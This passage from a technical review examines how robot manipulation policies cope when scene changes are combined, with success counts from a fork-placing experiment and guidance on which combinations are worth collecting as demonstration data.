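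The matching shows which cases changed outcome. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT passed all six separate tests but failed the combined one in 13.5% of cases. In another 13.75%, it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. Because these shares are nearly equal, the overall rates don't reveal that more than a quarter of the cases changed outcome. For VLA-JEPA, another model, the first outcome was more common than the second by 11 percentage points at medium severity. For SmolVLA, the second was more common by 5.5 points, though this difference was no longer significant when the team repeated the test. The effect of combining changes therefore seems to depend on the model.

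Some of the unexpected successes may be luck. A policy that fails 5% of the time at random, whatever the conditions, would pass all six separate tests in only 74% of cases but a single combined test in 95%. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for three models and found similar rates, but purely random failures would also produce similar rates. Checking whether the same cases changed outcome in both runs would be more informative.

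Their results don't directly contradict Fei and colleagues' finding. They predict success under independence by multiplying the six success rates without dividing by the clean rate, which counts a model's ordinary failures six times. For OpenVLA-OFT, correcting this would raise the prediction by about 18%, enough to turn a small surplus over the prediction into a shortfall.

Other recent benchmarks combine changes in ways that don't allow this comparison. Morgan et al. (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, include a condition that applies every change at once, but it can't show which pairs of changes interact. *RoboAug* tests three backgrounds, three distractors and four lighting conditions together, but its separate tests use different settings, such as 170 backgrounds and up to ten distractors.

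### New combinations of familiar changes

Anyone collecting data has to decide whether to record combinations of changes or only each change by itself. Five properties with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, but varying one property at a time from a standard scene takes only 16.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tried the less laborious approach on a real robot arm that had to put a fork in a container. They recorded ten demonstrations in each of the 16 settings, then tested the trained policies on pairs of changes that had never occurred together in those demonstrations. They also trained some of the policies on BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier recordings made with a similar robot. The table gives the number of successes in nine trials, one for each new combination.

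| Pair of changes | Varied separately, with earlier recordings | Varied separately, without them | Nothing varied, with earlier recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork type and fork position | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Fork type and container | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Fork type and table height | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Fork type and table texture | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Container and table texture | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Container and fork position | 5 | 0 | 2 |
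| Container and table height | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fork position and table texture | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Table height and table texture | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fork position and table height | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All pairs, out of 90 | 59 | 28 | 22 |

The policy needed both the varied demonstrations and the earlier recordings. The recordings mattered most when the fork moved. Without them, the number of successes on the four pairs of changes that included fork position fell from 20 in 36 trials to 1.

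Pairs of changes that included table texture, the only purely visual change here, succeeded in 64% of trials, and the other pairs in 67%. These totals don't really support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that pairs combine best when at least one change is purely visual. Fork type made a bigger difference. Pairs that included it succeeded in 32 of 36 trials, compared with 27 of 54 for pairs without it. The forks were similar enough to need much the same grasp. The pair that did worst combined a new fork position with a new table height, both of which change the grasp.

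The paper doesn't give this policy's success rate for each change alone. Some of the low scores may therefore come from poor performance on a single change rather than from the combination. Without those rates, we also can't calculate either measure of the combined effect.

Another test paired a second camera position with a marble tabletop. The training data included both, but showed the marble only from the first position. With the earlier recordings, the policy succeeded in all ten trials. It succeeded six times when trained without any marble, and once when trained without the second camera position. A policy can therefore handle a view and a texture together after seeing them only separately, at least for this camera position and tabletop. Without the earlier recordings, all three versions failed every time.

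Pre-trained encoders were not an adequate substitute for the robot recordings. On three of the pairs, the policy with a frozen R3M encoder succeeded in 2 of 27 trials, and the policy with frozen VC-1, another encoder designed for robots, succeeded in none. The policy with the earlier recordings succeeded in 15.

Varying some properties in the demonstrations can also make a policy less robust to changes in others. None of the demonstrations deliberately varied the distractors. Without the earlier recordings in the training data, a policy trained only in the standard scene succeeded in all 15 trials with new distractors, while two policies trained on varied scenes each succeeded in nine. Gao and colleagues suggest that the varied data may have introduced misleading associations. With the earlier recordings included, all three policies succeeded in every trial.

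In simulation, combining changes was easier and needed no earlier recordings. For most pairs of properties, varying each one separately worked almost as well as covering all 100 combinations of their settings. Varying only one property usually worked poorly, so training on one change rarely made up for a lack of training on the other.

The best strategy overall was to change one property at a time without resetting the previous ones, so that the scene passes through many combinations. With the earlier recordings, a policy trained this way in one kitchen succeeded in 31 of 40 trials in two new kitchens, where the worktop, lighting and clutter were all different. Resetting to the standard scene before varying the next property gave 24 successes, and varying nothing gave one.

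Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, also covered only selected combinations of objects, positions and environments. They report gains of more than 45% on real robots with a fifth to a tenth of the demonstrations. A team with a suitable collection of earlier recordings can reasonably vary tabletops and camera views separately, and combine changes in a demonstration only when they alter the same movement, as object position and table height do.
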